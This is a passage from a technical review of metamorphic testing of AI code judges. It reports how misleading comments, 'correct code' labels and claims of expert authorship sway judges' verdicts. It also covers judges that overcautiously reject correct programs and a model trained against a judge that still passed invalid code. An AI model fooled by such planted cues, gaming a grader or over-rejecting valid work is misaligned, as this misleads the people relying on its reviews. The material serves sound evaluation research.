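False descriptions increased false rejections the most. They cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs by 22 to 27 points in every language and raised its average false rejection rate from 13.5% to 38.0%. In an example from Moon and colleagues, the judge treated the false comment as true and cited it as a reason to reject the code.

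The words "correct code" had the opposite effect. They cut Claude's false rejection rate from 34.0% to 17.7%, but also raised its false acceptance rate from 20.6% to 37.4%. CodeLlama 34B, an older model specialised in code, accepted every correct Python program with this comment and 98% of the faulty ones. Longer assurances that an expert had written the program had much less effect. Perhaps a bare label has more influence because it resembles the answer the judge has to give.

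In the published examples of faulty programs with a flattering comment, the judge's reasoning was sound, but the judge still accepted the program. A check for explanations that contradict the verdict, like the one Jin and Chen ran, might catch such cases, but it would not catch the example with random names, where the reasoning was wrong.

Random names pushed verdicts towards acceptance in 80% of the comparisons across models and languages. Moon and colleagues suggest that models take long names as a sign of sophistication. They tested Gemini on Python programs with random names of between one and 48 letters. One-letter names made it stricter, while longer names made it more lenient, increasingly so with length. Names without meaning may also make a program harder to follow, so that the judge finds less to object to, but this would not by itself explain why one-letter names made Gemini stricter.

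Adding one unused function made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini more lenient. With eight, Gemini accepted 89.3% of the correct Python programs, up from 79.7%, and 53.4% of the faulty ones, up from 36.5%. The gap between these acceptance rates shrank from 43 percentage points to 36, so Gemini also became worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones. The eight functions made the programs more than five times their original length, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of length from that of the added code.

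Other judges may react differently. In *The effort halo*, the company Faros AI reports that extra comments, persuasive language, logging and error handling did not raise judges' scores in its own tests. In several of the experiments, added scaffolding lowered them.

Moon and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust. False descriptions changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 11.7, averaged across correct and faulty programs. But measuring the change in percentage points can make a judge that already rejects most correct programs look more robust than it is, because its acceptance rate cannot fall far. Llama accepted 20.9% of the correct programs before the alteration and 4.5% after it, so it lost nearly four fifths of its correct acceptances, while GPT-4o lost a little over a quarter.

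### What an average hides

All these figures are averages over many programs, so verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a tester renames the variables in 200 correct programs, and the judge then accepts 20 that it had rejected and rejects 12 that it had accepted.

> net change in accuracy = (20 − 12) / 200 = 4 percentage points
>
> flip rate = (20 + 12) / 200 = 16%

The flip rate can never be smaller than the net change, but it can be far larger. With random names, for example, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs rose from 84.7% to 87.3%. If these were results from a single run, the flip rate could be as low as 2.6%, or as high as 28.0% if GPT-4o had accepted all of the 15.3% it first rejected and rejected 12.7% it had first accepted. For false descriptions, the same calculation gives a minimum of 24.2%, so the change in the average is enough to show that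 many verdicts flipped.

Moon and colleagues report average accuracy, not flips per program. In the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, the share of rewrites that the judges rejected is a flip rate, but only in one direction. Amin and colleagues counted drops in a score. *Bias in the Loop* measures each item's consistency across repeated runs, and it puts its misleading cues in the prompt and leaves the code unchanged.

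On correct programs, the net change in accuracy equals the change in the false rejection rate with the sign reversed. A tester can therefore use it, but not the flip rate, to tell whether an alteration makes overcorrection worse. A tester who records the 20 and the 12 separately can calculate both the net change and the flip rate.

Recording the two directions separately also shows how strong the evidence is. A fair coin tossed 32 times gives a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about one time in five. The invented tester would have clear evidence that the judge is inconsistent, but very little that renaming makes it more lenient. Many of the smaller changes that Moon and colleagues measured in a single language, with 200 programs of each kind, are no larger than this difference. A change in the same direction across several languages and models is better evidence.

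### Steadier verdicts, more false rejections

Moon and colleagues tried to make one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, less easily swayed by having it write test cases first. It wrote at least three tests from the task description alone, each with an input and the expected output. It then received the Python program along with the tests and worked through them by reading the code, without running anything.

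The verdicts became somewhat steadier. The average effect of the six alterations fell from 5.2 points to 4.2 on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on faulty ones. False descriptions lowered accuracy on correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8, but the comment "correct code" still raised it by about 8 points. Moon and colleagues consider the improvement marginal.

Gemini also rejected more correct code. On unaltered code, its false rejection rate rose from 20.3% to 36.2%, a larger increase than any of the six alterations had caused under the ordinary prompt. Its false acceptance rate fell only from 36.5% to 30.3%. A tester who tracked only stability would have recorded an improvement and missed the rise in false rejections. The cause may have been wrong expected outputs in the tests or mistakes in tracing the code, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

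CodeLlama 7B was steady for the opposite reason: it accepted most programs, whether correct or faulty. On Python programs, the alterations changed its accuracy by about four points on average, less than half the change for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. Before any alteration, it accepted 95% of the correct programs and 89% of the faulty ones, much like the imaginary judge that accepts everything.

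### Choosing between two programs

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges on three tasks: writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests, which are small tests of one part of a program. They also altered the inputs and report that all the judges were unstable and sensitive to changes such as reordered answers, renamed variables and misleading comments.

In the benchmark's main format, the judge sees two answers to the same task, one good and one bad, and has to pick the good one. Guessing would be right half the time. An earlier version of the paper, *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), gives these averages over the three tasks:

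| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 56.4% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, beat Self-Taught-70B, a much larger model trained specifically to judge. On the hardest code-writing tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 43.9% of the time, worse than guessing.

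Swapping the two answers is a simple invariance test because their order doesn't change which program is better. In the 2025 version, accuracy differed by up to 14% depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer the second answer on all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order.

The 2025 version also tested judges on code without its comments. Average accuracy across 12 judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. Ten did worse, by up to about three points, and two did slightly better. When judges saw the whole reply, including any explanation around the code, the average rose to 71.4%.

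A one-point loss is much smaller than the effect of false descriptions on GPT-4o, but the two experiments are hard to compare. One removed the original comments, which were probably mostly accurate, and the other added false ones. The experiment that removed comments also made the judge choose between two answers. Removing the comments from both may make a judge harsher on both, but it may well still choose correctly. Choosing between two programs therefore hides overcorrection, since a judge that would reject every program shown alone could still get a perfect score.

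When ten of the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they gave the correct and the faulty program the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. A tie shows that the judge couldn't tell the programs apart, but not whether it scored both high or both low. These results are useful for ranking candidate patches, but a team that uses a judge to block changes still needs to know how often it rejects correct code.

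### Is a false comment a fair test?

A comment has no effect when a program runs. A function that adds the even numbers still does so with the comment "Return the sum of the odd numbers" above it. Moon and colleagues told their judges to decide whether the code implements the task, so a misleading comment should not change the verdict.

A good human reviewer might still refuse to approve a function with a false comment, because the next developer could believe the comment and "repair" correct code. If a team has asked its judge to assess code quality as well as behaviour, the judge is right to object to the comment, and a change from accept to reject is not an error. Instructions that cast the judge as a senior engineer doing code review, as Jin and Chen's did, make it easier to read the task as including code quality, even though the question that follows is about the requirement. Whether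 the invariance relation holds therefore depends on what the judge was told to assess, and readers can interpret the flips in a study that uses false comments only if the study states its instructions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, use a scale that keeps behaviour and quality apart. It scores a program by the work it needs before release:

- **5:** ready to use
- **4:** works correctly, but needs small changes to improve its quality
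- **3:** works correctly, but needs major restructuring to improve its quality
- **2:** needs a small repair to work correctly
- **1:** needs a major repair to work correctly
- **0:** easier to rewrite than to repair

A false comment could reasonably lower a correct program's score from 5 to 4, but never below 3. On a scale like this, a tester could replace the strict relation with a weaker one, under which the version with the comment deserves at least 3 if the original does. A judge could then lower the score because of the comment and still pass the test, as long as it did not also judge the code broken.

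Comments about the author raise a different problem because beginners probably write more faulty programs than experts. A reader who cannot tell whether a program works therefore has some reason to consider who wrote it. Moon's templates even include an explicit warning that the code may contain errors. But the judge can examine the code itself, and anyone who wants a change approved can claim to be an expert. Moon and colleagues also added the comments to correct and faulty programs alike, so in their experiment the comments carried no information about correctness.

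When the judge changes its verdict on the program's behaviour, one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if the change is understandable. The dispute is over what caused the error and whether it would also occur in ordinary work. Few developers label their own code as a beginner's and warn that it will fail, but outdated comments are common.

Names can mislead in the same way. Replacing a name with random letters removes information, whereas calling the running total `product` adds false information. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tests whether misleading names shift a model's answers toward what the names suggest or merely change them. The paper studies understanding code, not judging it, but the same comparison would help to distinguish a code judge that is misled by false names from one that fails when useful names are missing.

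### Harsher or only less steady

Of the six alterations, only false descriptions and comments about a novice author made all three judges in the table reject more correct programs. Code that just looked odd did not generally cause false rejections in these experiments. Random names barely changed GPT-4o's false rejection rate and lowered Gemini's and Claude's, so unfamiliar names are probably not the main reason these judges reject correct code.

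This does not contradict Crupi and colleagues. They could observe only changes from accept to reject, and they also altered the structure of the code, which Moon and colleagues did not do.

The comment "correct code" is the clearest case of a change in leniency. It raised Claude's acceptance of correct and faulty programs by almost the same amount, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.5%. The comment made Claude less strict without helping it understand the programs. A team that looked only at the fall in false rejections could have wrongly concluded that the comment fixed overcorrection.

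False descriptions made GPT-4o both harsher and less accurate. Its acceptance rate fell further for correct programs than for faulty ones, which narrowed the gap between the two rates from 46 points to about 39.

Wang and colleagues did not try to mislead the judges, but still found signs that they were too harsh. Half of the study's 1,962 programs pass all their tests, and the true scores average 2.45 on the study's scale. They tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with three methods of judging, and all six combinations gave lower averages, from 1.16 to 1.96. Wang and colleagues report that the judges often invented flaws in behaviour and quality. The averages do not show how many correct programs scored below 3, since being too hard on faulty programs would also lower a judge's average.

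False descriptions are the most productive alteration in these studies for finding hidden false rejections, but also the easiest to dispute. They turn many acceptances of correct code into rejections, which count as errors only if the judge had to assess behaviour alone. Renaming variables is easier to defend, and it can still expose individual false rejections when the average does not move, provided that the tester counts the changes from accept to reject. Some of those changes might have appeared anyway if the judge had read the unchanged program twice.

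## Validity checks: noise, and rewrites that change behaviour

A verdict that flips after a rewrite can mislead a tester in two ways. The verdict might also have flipped if the tester had rerun the judge on the unchanged program, in which case the rewrite was not the cause. Or the rewrite might have broken the program, so that the judge was right to accept the original and reject the new version.

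### How much verdicts vary on their own

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

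Yagubyan (2026) found in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation in verdicts from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. In the main experiment, at temperature one, each model chose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, only three of which concerned coding. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on the task. Most of the variation came from a few tasks. The median across tasks was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model exceeded 20% on eight tasks. These figures are probably higher than repeat noise alone would produce on ordinary cases, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs.

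Yagubyan's measure also differs from repeat noise, which is how often two runs disagree. If a judge rejects a program on 10% of runs and accepts it on the rest, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1).

*Bias in the Loop* reports a direct test for code. Three judges saw the same pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench twice, in separate conversations, and chose the better answer each time. The table shows how often the second choice differed from the first. One judge is a proprietary model that the paper calls only "GPT", and the other two are small models that anyone can download.

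| Judge | Written code | Repaired code | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 14.9% | 7.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 8.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 41.4% | 34.3% | 49.6% |

On written code, GPT also changed its choice more often on hard pairs (21.5%) than on easy ones (6.9%). If a tester rewrote the programs in those hard pairs and saw 20% of the choices change, the rewriting might have had no effect. A judge that accepts or rejects one program at a time may change its verdicts more or less often than this, so a tester has to measure its noise separately.

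Low repeat noise can come from a steady bias. The same researchers added misleading cues to the prompt, and some of these made the judges more consistent. On written code, a cue that described the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's consistency from 58.6% to 86.1%. With the cue, the judge was right 92.6% of the time when the correct program came first and 8.4% of the time when it came second, so it was choosing the first program almost regardless of the code. When the prompt praised the first answer's formatting and trivia, GPT's consistency on unit tests rose from 69.9% to 81.6%, but its accuracy with the correct answer first fell from 77.5% to 61.0%.

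### The excess flip rate

To estimate the effect of rewriting, a tester can subtract the noise:

> excess flip rate = flip rate after rewriting − repeat noise

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used this measure on judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent complied with a written safety policy. They rewrote the policy but not the record, which corresponds to rewriting a specification rather than a program. Their rates are therefore weak evidence of how code judges react to rewritten code.

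The researchers ran every judge at temperature zero. They gave it each unchanged case three times to measure repeat noise, then gave it the same case with each of five rewritten policies. Three of the rewrites were meant to preserve the policy's meaning: one changed the sentence structure, one substituted synonyms, and one moved the exceptions to the front. Three people compared samples of these policies with the originals on six points, including the scope of the rules and the list of exceptions. They certified a rewrite as equivalent only if all three agreed that none of the six points had changed.

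The table combines the results for the certified rewrites. The middle column is the sum of the other two.

| Judge | Repeat noise | Flip rate after rewriting | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | −0.8% |

GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini changed their verdicts about equally often after rewriting, but for different reasons. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes could be noise, as it did not change its verdict detectably more often after rewriting than on repetition. Almost all of Gemini's changes were due to the new wording. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five models, changed its verdict slightly less often after rewriting than on repetition, so there is no sign that the rewrites affected it overall.

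The other two rewrites were only near equivalents. One softened "must not" to "should avoid", and the other put the conditions for a safe verdict before those for an unsafe one. Claude's excess flip rates for these were 4.9% and 6.8%, compared with 3.6% for the certified rewrites. Counting them as equivalent would have made Claude look less stable than it was, because a softer rule can justify a different verdict.

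Weng and colleagues also counted "unreasonable" flips, meaning flips on clear-cut cases after certified rewrites. These made up 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's flips and contributed to its grade of "Fragile". But the count does not subtract noise. GPT-5.6-sol flipped no more often after rewriting than when the same input was repeated, so noise could account for these flips too.

Missing verdicts can matter more than either correction. In 153 of Gemini's 735 certified comparisons, the reply to the rewritten policy was too malformed to read. The 7.6% excludes these replies, and counting them all as flips would raise it to 26.6%. Testers of code judges should likewise report unreadable replies separately, since dropping them can make a judge look more stable than it is.

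### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 400 correct programs and one checked rewrite of each. The judge reads every original twice and every rewrite once. The tester compares the first verdict on the original with the second, and then with the verdict on the rewrite. The results (invented) are:

| | Rewrite changes the verdict | Rewrite leaves it the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Repetition changes the verdict** | 12 | 16 |
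| **Repetition leaves it the same** | 44 | 328 |

> flip rate = (12 + 44) / 400 = 14%
>
> repeat noise = (12 + 16) / 400 = 7%
>
> excess flip rate = 14% − 7% = 7%

Half of the flips are therefore no more than repetition alone would produce. To see how precise the 7% is, the tester needs the programs on which only one of the comparisons changed. Let b be the 44 that changed only after rewriting, c the 16 that changed only on repetition, and n the 400 programs:

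> standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(60 − 1.96) / 400 = 1.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 3.3% to 10.7%. This excludes zero, which is good evidence that rewriting has an effect. With 100 programs and the same flip rates (b = 11, c = 4), the interval would run from about −0.5% to 14.5%, and the tester could not rule out that all the extra flips were due to chance.

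This formula accounts for both comparisons using the same programs, so the 12 programs that flipped both times cancel out. Those programs may be borderline cases, or their first verdict may have been atypical. Treating the two rates as coming from separate groups of programs would give a wider interval here, from about 2.8% to 11.2%.

If each program has several rewrites, the formula no longer applies, because the verdicts on those rewrites are related. Weng and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They draw cases at random with replacement, keeping all the verdicts on each case together, and recalculate the excess. They repeat this 10,000 times and get the interval from the spread of the results.

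Noise and the effect of rewrites also have to be measured with the same kind of comparison. Suppose a judge gives its less common verdict on 10% of runs. Two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a single run will disagree with the majority of three others only about 12% of the time. A tester who compared rewrites with a majority but subtracted the disagreement between single runs would underestimate the rewrites' effect by about six percentage points. Weng and colleagues calculate noise from pairs of single runs and use the majority of three runs as each case's reference verdict. If they compared the rewrites with that majority, their excess rates are somewhat too low.

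To measure overcorrection, the tester should count only changes from accept to reject. Among correct programs that the judge accepted the first time, the tester should compare the share it rejects when it reads the same code again with the share it rejects after a rewrite. The first share is the baseline, and it would also correct for the selection of accepted programs in the experiment by Crupi and colleagues.

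The excess flip rate is measured over a whole set of programs, so it doesn't show which flips the rewriting caused. To check a single program, the tester can run the judge repeatedly on both versions. If the judge accepts the original ten times out of ten and rejects the rewrite nine times out of ten, noise is a poor explanation for the difference. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Running the judge that many times on every program would be expensive, but a tester could do so only for the programs that flipped.

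### When the rewrite breaks the program

Repeating the judgement will not reveal whether a rewrite has introduced a fault. If it has, a good judge will keep accepting the original and rejecting the rewrite, so the change in verdict will look like a stable reaction to the form of the code.

The exchange of a `for` loop for a `while` loop, one of the most common rewrites, can go wrong in this way. Here is another correct version of the function that adds up even numbers. It uses `continue`, which skips the rest of the loop's body and moves on to the next number:

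```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 != 0:
            continue
        total += n
    return total
```

A simple tool might turn it into this:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers):
        if numbers[i] % 2 != 0:
            continue
        total += numbers[i]
        i += 1
    return total
```

When the new version reaches an odd number, `continue` skips `i += 1`, so the function checks the same number forever. On [2, 4] it correctly returns 6, but on [2, 3] it never finishes. The `while` loop in the first section was safe because nothing in its body could skip the increment. Lin warns, in the instructions for a tool that transforms C programs, that the tool's loop conversion is incorrect if the body contains `continue`.

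A few rewrites that break the program can distort a count of false rejections. Suppose a judge has accepted 1,000 correct programs, and the tester's tool breaks 50 of them when it rewrites them. The judge rejects 45 of the broken rewrites and 95 of the 950 sound ones. The tester records 140 false rejections, but 45 of them, almost a third, are correct rejections of broken programs.

Rewrites that change behaviour are common in published tools. For *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen collected 94 supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations from 28 publications. They obtained working code for 39 of these, from four publications, and applied it to C and C++ functions from open-source projects. They checked up to 20 results of each transformation by hand and found that 23 of the 39 changed what the program did.

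One of the faulty transformations moved a variable's declaration into the first loop that used it, so the variable was out of scope in a second loop that also used it. A compiler would normally catch this mistake, but not the endless loop above.

Hort and colleagues excluded a transformation as soon as they found one bad result, so excluding 23 of 39 does not mean that 59% of rewritten programs were broken. They also used the tools on code that the developers had not designed them for. For example, one renaming tool failed on functions that contained assembly code. The 16 transformations that passed may still be unsafe. A transformation that breaks one program in ten would pass a check of 20 programs about 12% of the time, and a few of the 16 applied to fewer than 20 functions, so they could not be checked that many times.

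Hort and colleagues then used these 16 to test two small models trained to detect security flaws. The models' predictions changed in 49% of cases, about equally in both directions, which is close to what unrelated predictions would produce. Code judges are much larger models doing a different task, so we should not expect similar rates from them.

### Why no tool can check every rewrite

A perfect equivalence checker would solve this problem, but none can exist. Consider two functions:

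```python
def first(x):
    mystery()
    return 0

def second(x):
    return 0
```

Suppose `mystery()` has no visible effect and never crashes, but might run forever. The two functions are equivalent only if it finishes. A checker that always gave the right answer would therefore reveal whether any such code finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Equivalence is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide it for all pairs of programs and always terminate (*EquiBench*, 2025).

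This rules out a general method, but not proofs about particular programs. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) notes that people can determine equivalence for much real code. In practice, a tester can therefore either use only rewrites that are safe by construction or run both versions and compare their behaviour.

A rewrite is safe by construction if its rules exclude every case where it could change behaviour. A loop converter could skip any loop that contains `continue`, or add the increment before each `continue`. A renaming tool must check that the new name is not already in use. Such rules are easier to write for small changes, so the safest rewrites may also be the least likely to expose a judge's mistakes.

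Testers can check any rewrite by running the code, but only on the inputs they try. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines a rewrite as safe if, on every possible input, both versions return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same external effects, and either both finish or both run forever. In practice, the researchers check only that every test in the project's test suite gives the same result before and after the rewrite.

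If all the tests for the even-number function used lists of even numbers, the endless loop would pass. Random inputs would soon include an odd number, but they can miss rarer differences. If two versions differ on one input in a thousand, 1,000 random inputs will miss the difference about 37% of the time. The tester also needs a time limit, so a version that never finishes counts as different. The specification should cover every input used, since two versions may differ only on inputs it doesn't cover.

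A tester can also check the transformation itself before using it. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) generates transformations automatically, tries each on a set of validation programs, and discards any that changes the behaviour of even one program.

Combining the two approaches is safer still. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tests models that judge whether a reorganised program still behaves as before. It uses only edits that leave the control flow, return values, printed output and exceptions unchanged, then compiles and runs the edited programs as a further check. A tester of code judges could do the same and also read the programs behind a sample of the flipped verdicts, where broken rewrites are most likely to turn up.

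### Three conditions for a valid test

Even a correct rewrite can make a bad test if the metamorphic relation does not suit the judge. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models on language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its manual review of 937 reported violations found that only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms occurred because it is hard to change ordinary language in a way that guarantees the expected result.

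Ludwick and Hsiao, whose SANE system designs tests for a particular judge, divide validity into three questions. The table gives examples of how these questions apply to code judges.

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the relation fit the judge's task? | The tester deletes the comments and expects the same verdict, but the judge's instructions also cover documentation |
| Does the case carry out the intended change? | A language model that should have replaced a loop only renames a variable |
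| Does the expected relation hold for this case? | The tool replaces the loop as intended, but a `continue` makes the new version run for ever |

A test is valid only if the relation fits, the case carries out the change, and the expected result holds. The probability that a test is valid is therefore the probability of the first condition, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two.

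Ludwick and Hsiao used this check to compare SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness. They put each question to GPT-5.2 in three separate calls and took the majority answer. The tests covered five qualities of ordinary text, such as fluency and toxicity, and did not include code.

| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Relation fits the task | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Case carries out the change | 70.8% | 86.0% |
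| Expected relation holds | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| All three | 56.8% | 60.6% |

About four in ten potential tests failed in each system. More of the harness's tests than SANE's failed the first condition, because the harness applies the same kinds of change to every judge. For instance, changing a text's layout should not affect a verdict on whether it is faithful to its source, but may reasonably affect a verdict on whether it looks professional. SANE chose more suitable changes but carried them out less reliably. Its main advantage was variety. It produced 77 groups of tests in which most of the sampled cases were valid, compared with 21 for the harness.

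The third condition almost always held for text, but it may fail more often for code, where one overlooked `continue` can change which verdict is correct. Running the programs checks the condition better than asking a language model, which might make the same mistake as the judge.

Human review can catch some invalid tests. When Dev and colleagues, who built the harness, reviewed its edited records of AI agents, they had to correct 14 of the 16 meant to break the rules, but only 2 of the 16 meant to comply. Without that review, a judge that correctly noticed a failed edit could have been marked wrong.

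Validating the tests does not remove noise between repeated runs, however. Ludwick and Hsiao ran each judge once per input and counted a group of tests as having found a fault if even one valid case broke its relation. SANE found faults with 31 of its 77 groups. Some of its relations allow a small margin for random variation in scores, but without repeated runs it is unclear how many of the 31 would find a fault again.

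## Indirect evidence from program understanding and coding agents

Experiments that tested code judges on rewritten programs mostly used models from 2023 to 2025. The evidence on stronger models comes from tests of newer judges on programs that were not rewritten, and from tests that used rewritten programs but gave the models a different task, such as predicting a program's output or repairing a bug. Neither kind of test measures how rewriting a program affects a strong judge's verdict.

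### Newer judges, tested without rewrites

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues found that reviewers that could run code rejected about 9% of correct patches, averaged over three Claude 5.5 models. Opus, the strongest, rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every effort level. Haiku, the smallest, rejected 2 at low effort, 7 at medium and 4 at high.

Opus also reviewed 20 of the patches a second time, and none of its verdicts changed. If its verdicts rarely change on a repeat review, a tester could attribute almost any flip after a rewrite to the rewrite itself. But with only 20 repeat reviews, the true rate of change could be as high as 16%.

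Judges that only read code can miss much cruder problems. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) studied a model that was trained to write code with rewards from a strong judge. After training, about two thirds of the model's answers were not valid Python. Yet the share of problems on which the judge accepted at least one of 32 answers fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. This measure exaggerates how lenient the judge is with a single program, because one wrong acceptance in 32 is enough for a problem to count.

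Smaller models still reject a lot of correct code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two downloadable models write programs and then judge their own work with a single word, Yes or No. They report the share of programs that passed the tests (p), the share that the model accepted (y), and its balanced accuracy (b), which is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. Both error rates follow from these figures:

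> false rejection rate = 1 − y − (1 − p)(2b − 1)
>
> false acceptance rate = y − p(2b − 1)

| Judge and benchmark | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, LiveCodeBench | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, BigCodeBench | 18% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 50% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BigCodeBench | 45% | 32% |

gpt-oss rejected half of the correct programs it had written for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. On a subset of those problems, Qwen3-Coder's false rejection rate, calculated the same way, was 28% in Python, 47% in C++ and 51% in Java. This suggests that a rate measured in one language may not hold in another, although the comparison was not a metamorphic test because the programs were not translations of one another.

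The one-word format put gpt-oss at a disadvantage because it normally reasons before answering. When Campos and colleagues let it reason on 498 programs, its balanced accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8%, which is consistent with the good results of reasoning models on CodeJudgeBench.

### Signals that a verdict is wrong

Campos and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether signals from the model can predict which of its verdicts are right. If they could, a team might find suspicious rejections without rewriting any code. The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The other methods they tried use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the program. One is a small classifier trained on the activations behind verdicts already known to be right or wrong.

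Each predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right verdict above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For gpt-oss, the classifier scored 0.83 on LiveCodeBench, where it was trained, but 0.48 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve more practical programming. No predictor transferred reliably between the two benchmarks. Changing the programming language lowered scores less, with the best predictors for Qwen3-Coder falling from 0.76 to 0.73.

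A team therefore could not train such a predictor on a public benchmark and trust it to sort rejections of private code. Training one on the team's own code would require labels that the team lacks. A metamorphic test needs no training, although it misses the judge's consistent errors.

A predictor would also not be much help in deciding which verdict in a flipped pair is wrong. Much of its success came from recognising problems on which the judge was unreliable, but both verdicts in a flipped pair concern the same problem. The trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 at telling a right verdict from a wrong one on two programs for the same problem, in a language they had not trained on.

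### Predicting a program's output

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (April 2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested how well models work out what code does, an ability that a judge needs. They gave 14 models short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark, each with an input, and asked for the exact output. If a function added up the even numbers in a list, the correct output for [1, 2, 4] would be 6.

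The researchers then made two sets of changed functions. In one, they rewrote the structure, for example by replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop or adding code with no effect. In the other, they replaced every name with a common one drawn at random from popular Python projects, so the names were ordinary but probably irrelevant. They ran each changed function on the original input to confirm that the output was the same. One input is enough here because the right answer depends only on that input.

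The table shows the percentage of outputs that six of the models predicted correctly.

| Model | Original | Structural rewrites | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 42.6 | 43.0 | 40.5 |

Most of the models were largely robust. New names lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. Excluding GPT-5.2, which lost 23 points, the average drop was less than three.

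The code changes may not have caused GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy. Its accuracy on the original functions and inputs also fell, from 99% to 76%, when the researchers added instructions to consider types and exceptions (errors that stop a program). GPT-5.2 may have learned the benchmark in its published form, but the experiment does not test this. The researchers also used the model only at its default settings.

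With the added instructions, GPT-5.2 also got about 4% of its previously correct cases wrong by predicting an exception that does not occur, which resembles overcorrection. Gemini and GPT-5 Nano lost no accuracy with the same instructions.

A judge that predicts a program's outputs on several inputs by reading the code could reject a correct program after one wrong prediction. Spiess and colleagues made ten new inputs for each of 684 functions and counted the functions for which a model predicted every output correctly. Gemini predicted all ten correctly for 97% of the functions, GPT-5 Nano for 83% and GPT-5.2 for 56%. GPT-5 Nano was right on 97% of the individual inputs, so its errors were spread over many functions.

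In another respect, predicting outputs is easier than judging, because there is no specification to interpret. A model that predicts outputs well may still add requirements to a specification or misread it when judging code, and these errors together account for a quarter of the false rejections that Jin and Chen classified.

### Memorised solutions as a rival explanation

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models repair bugs by working out the fault or by remembering the published fix. Seven models tried to repair Java functions, with ten attempts at each bug in its original form and ten after the code was rewritten. The rewrites replaced names with plausible synonyms and changed loops and conditions.

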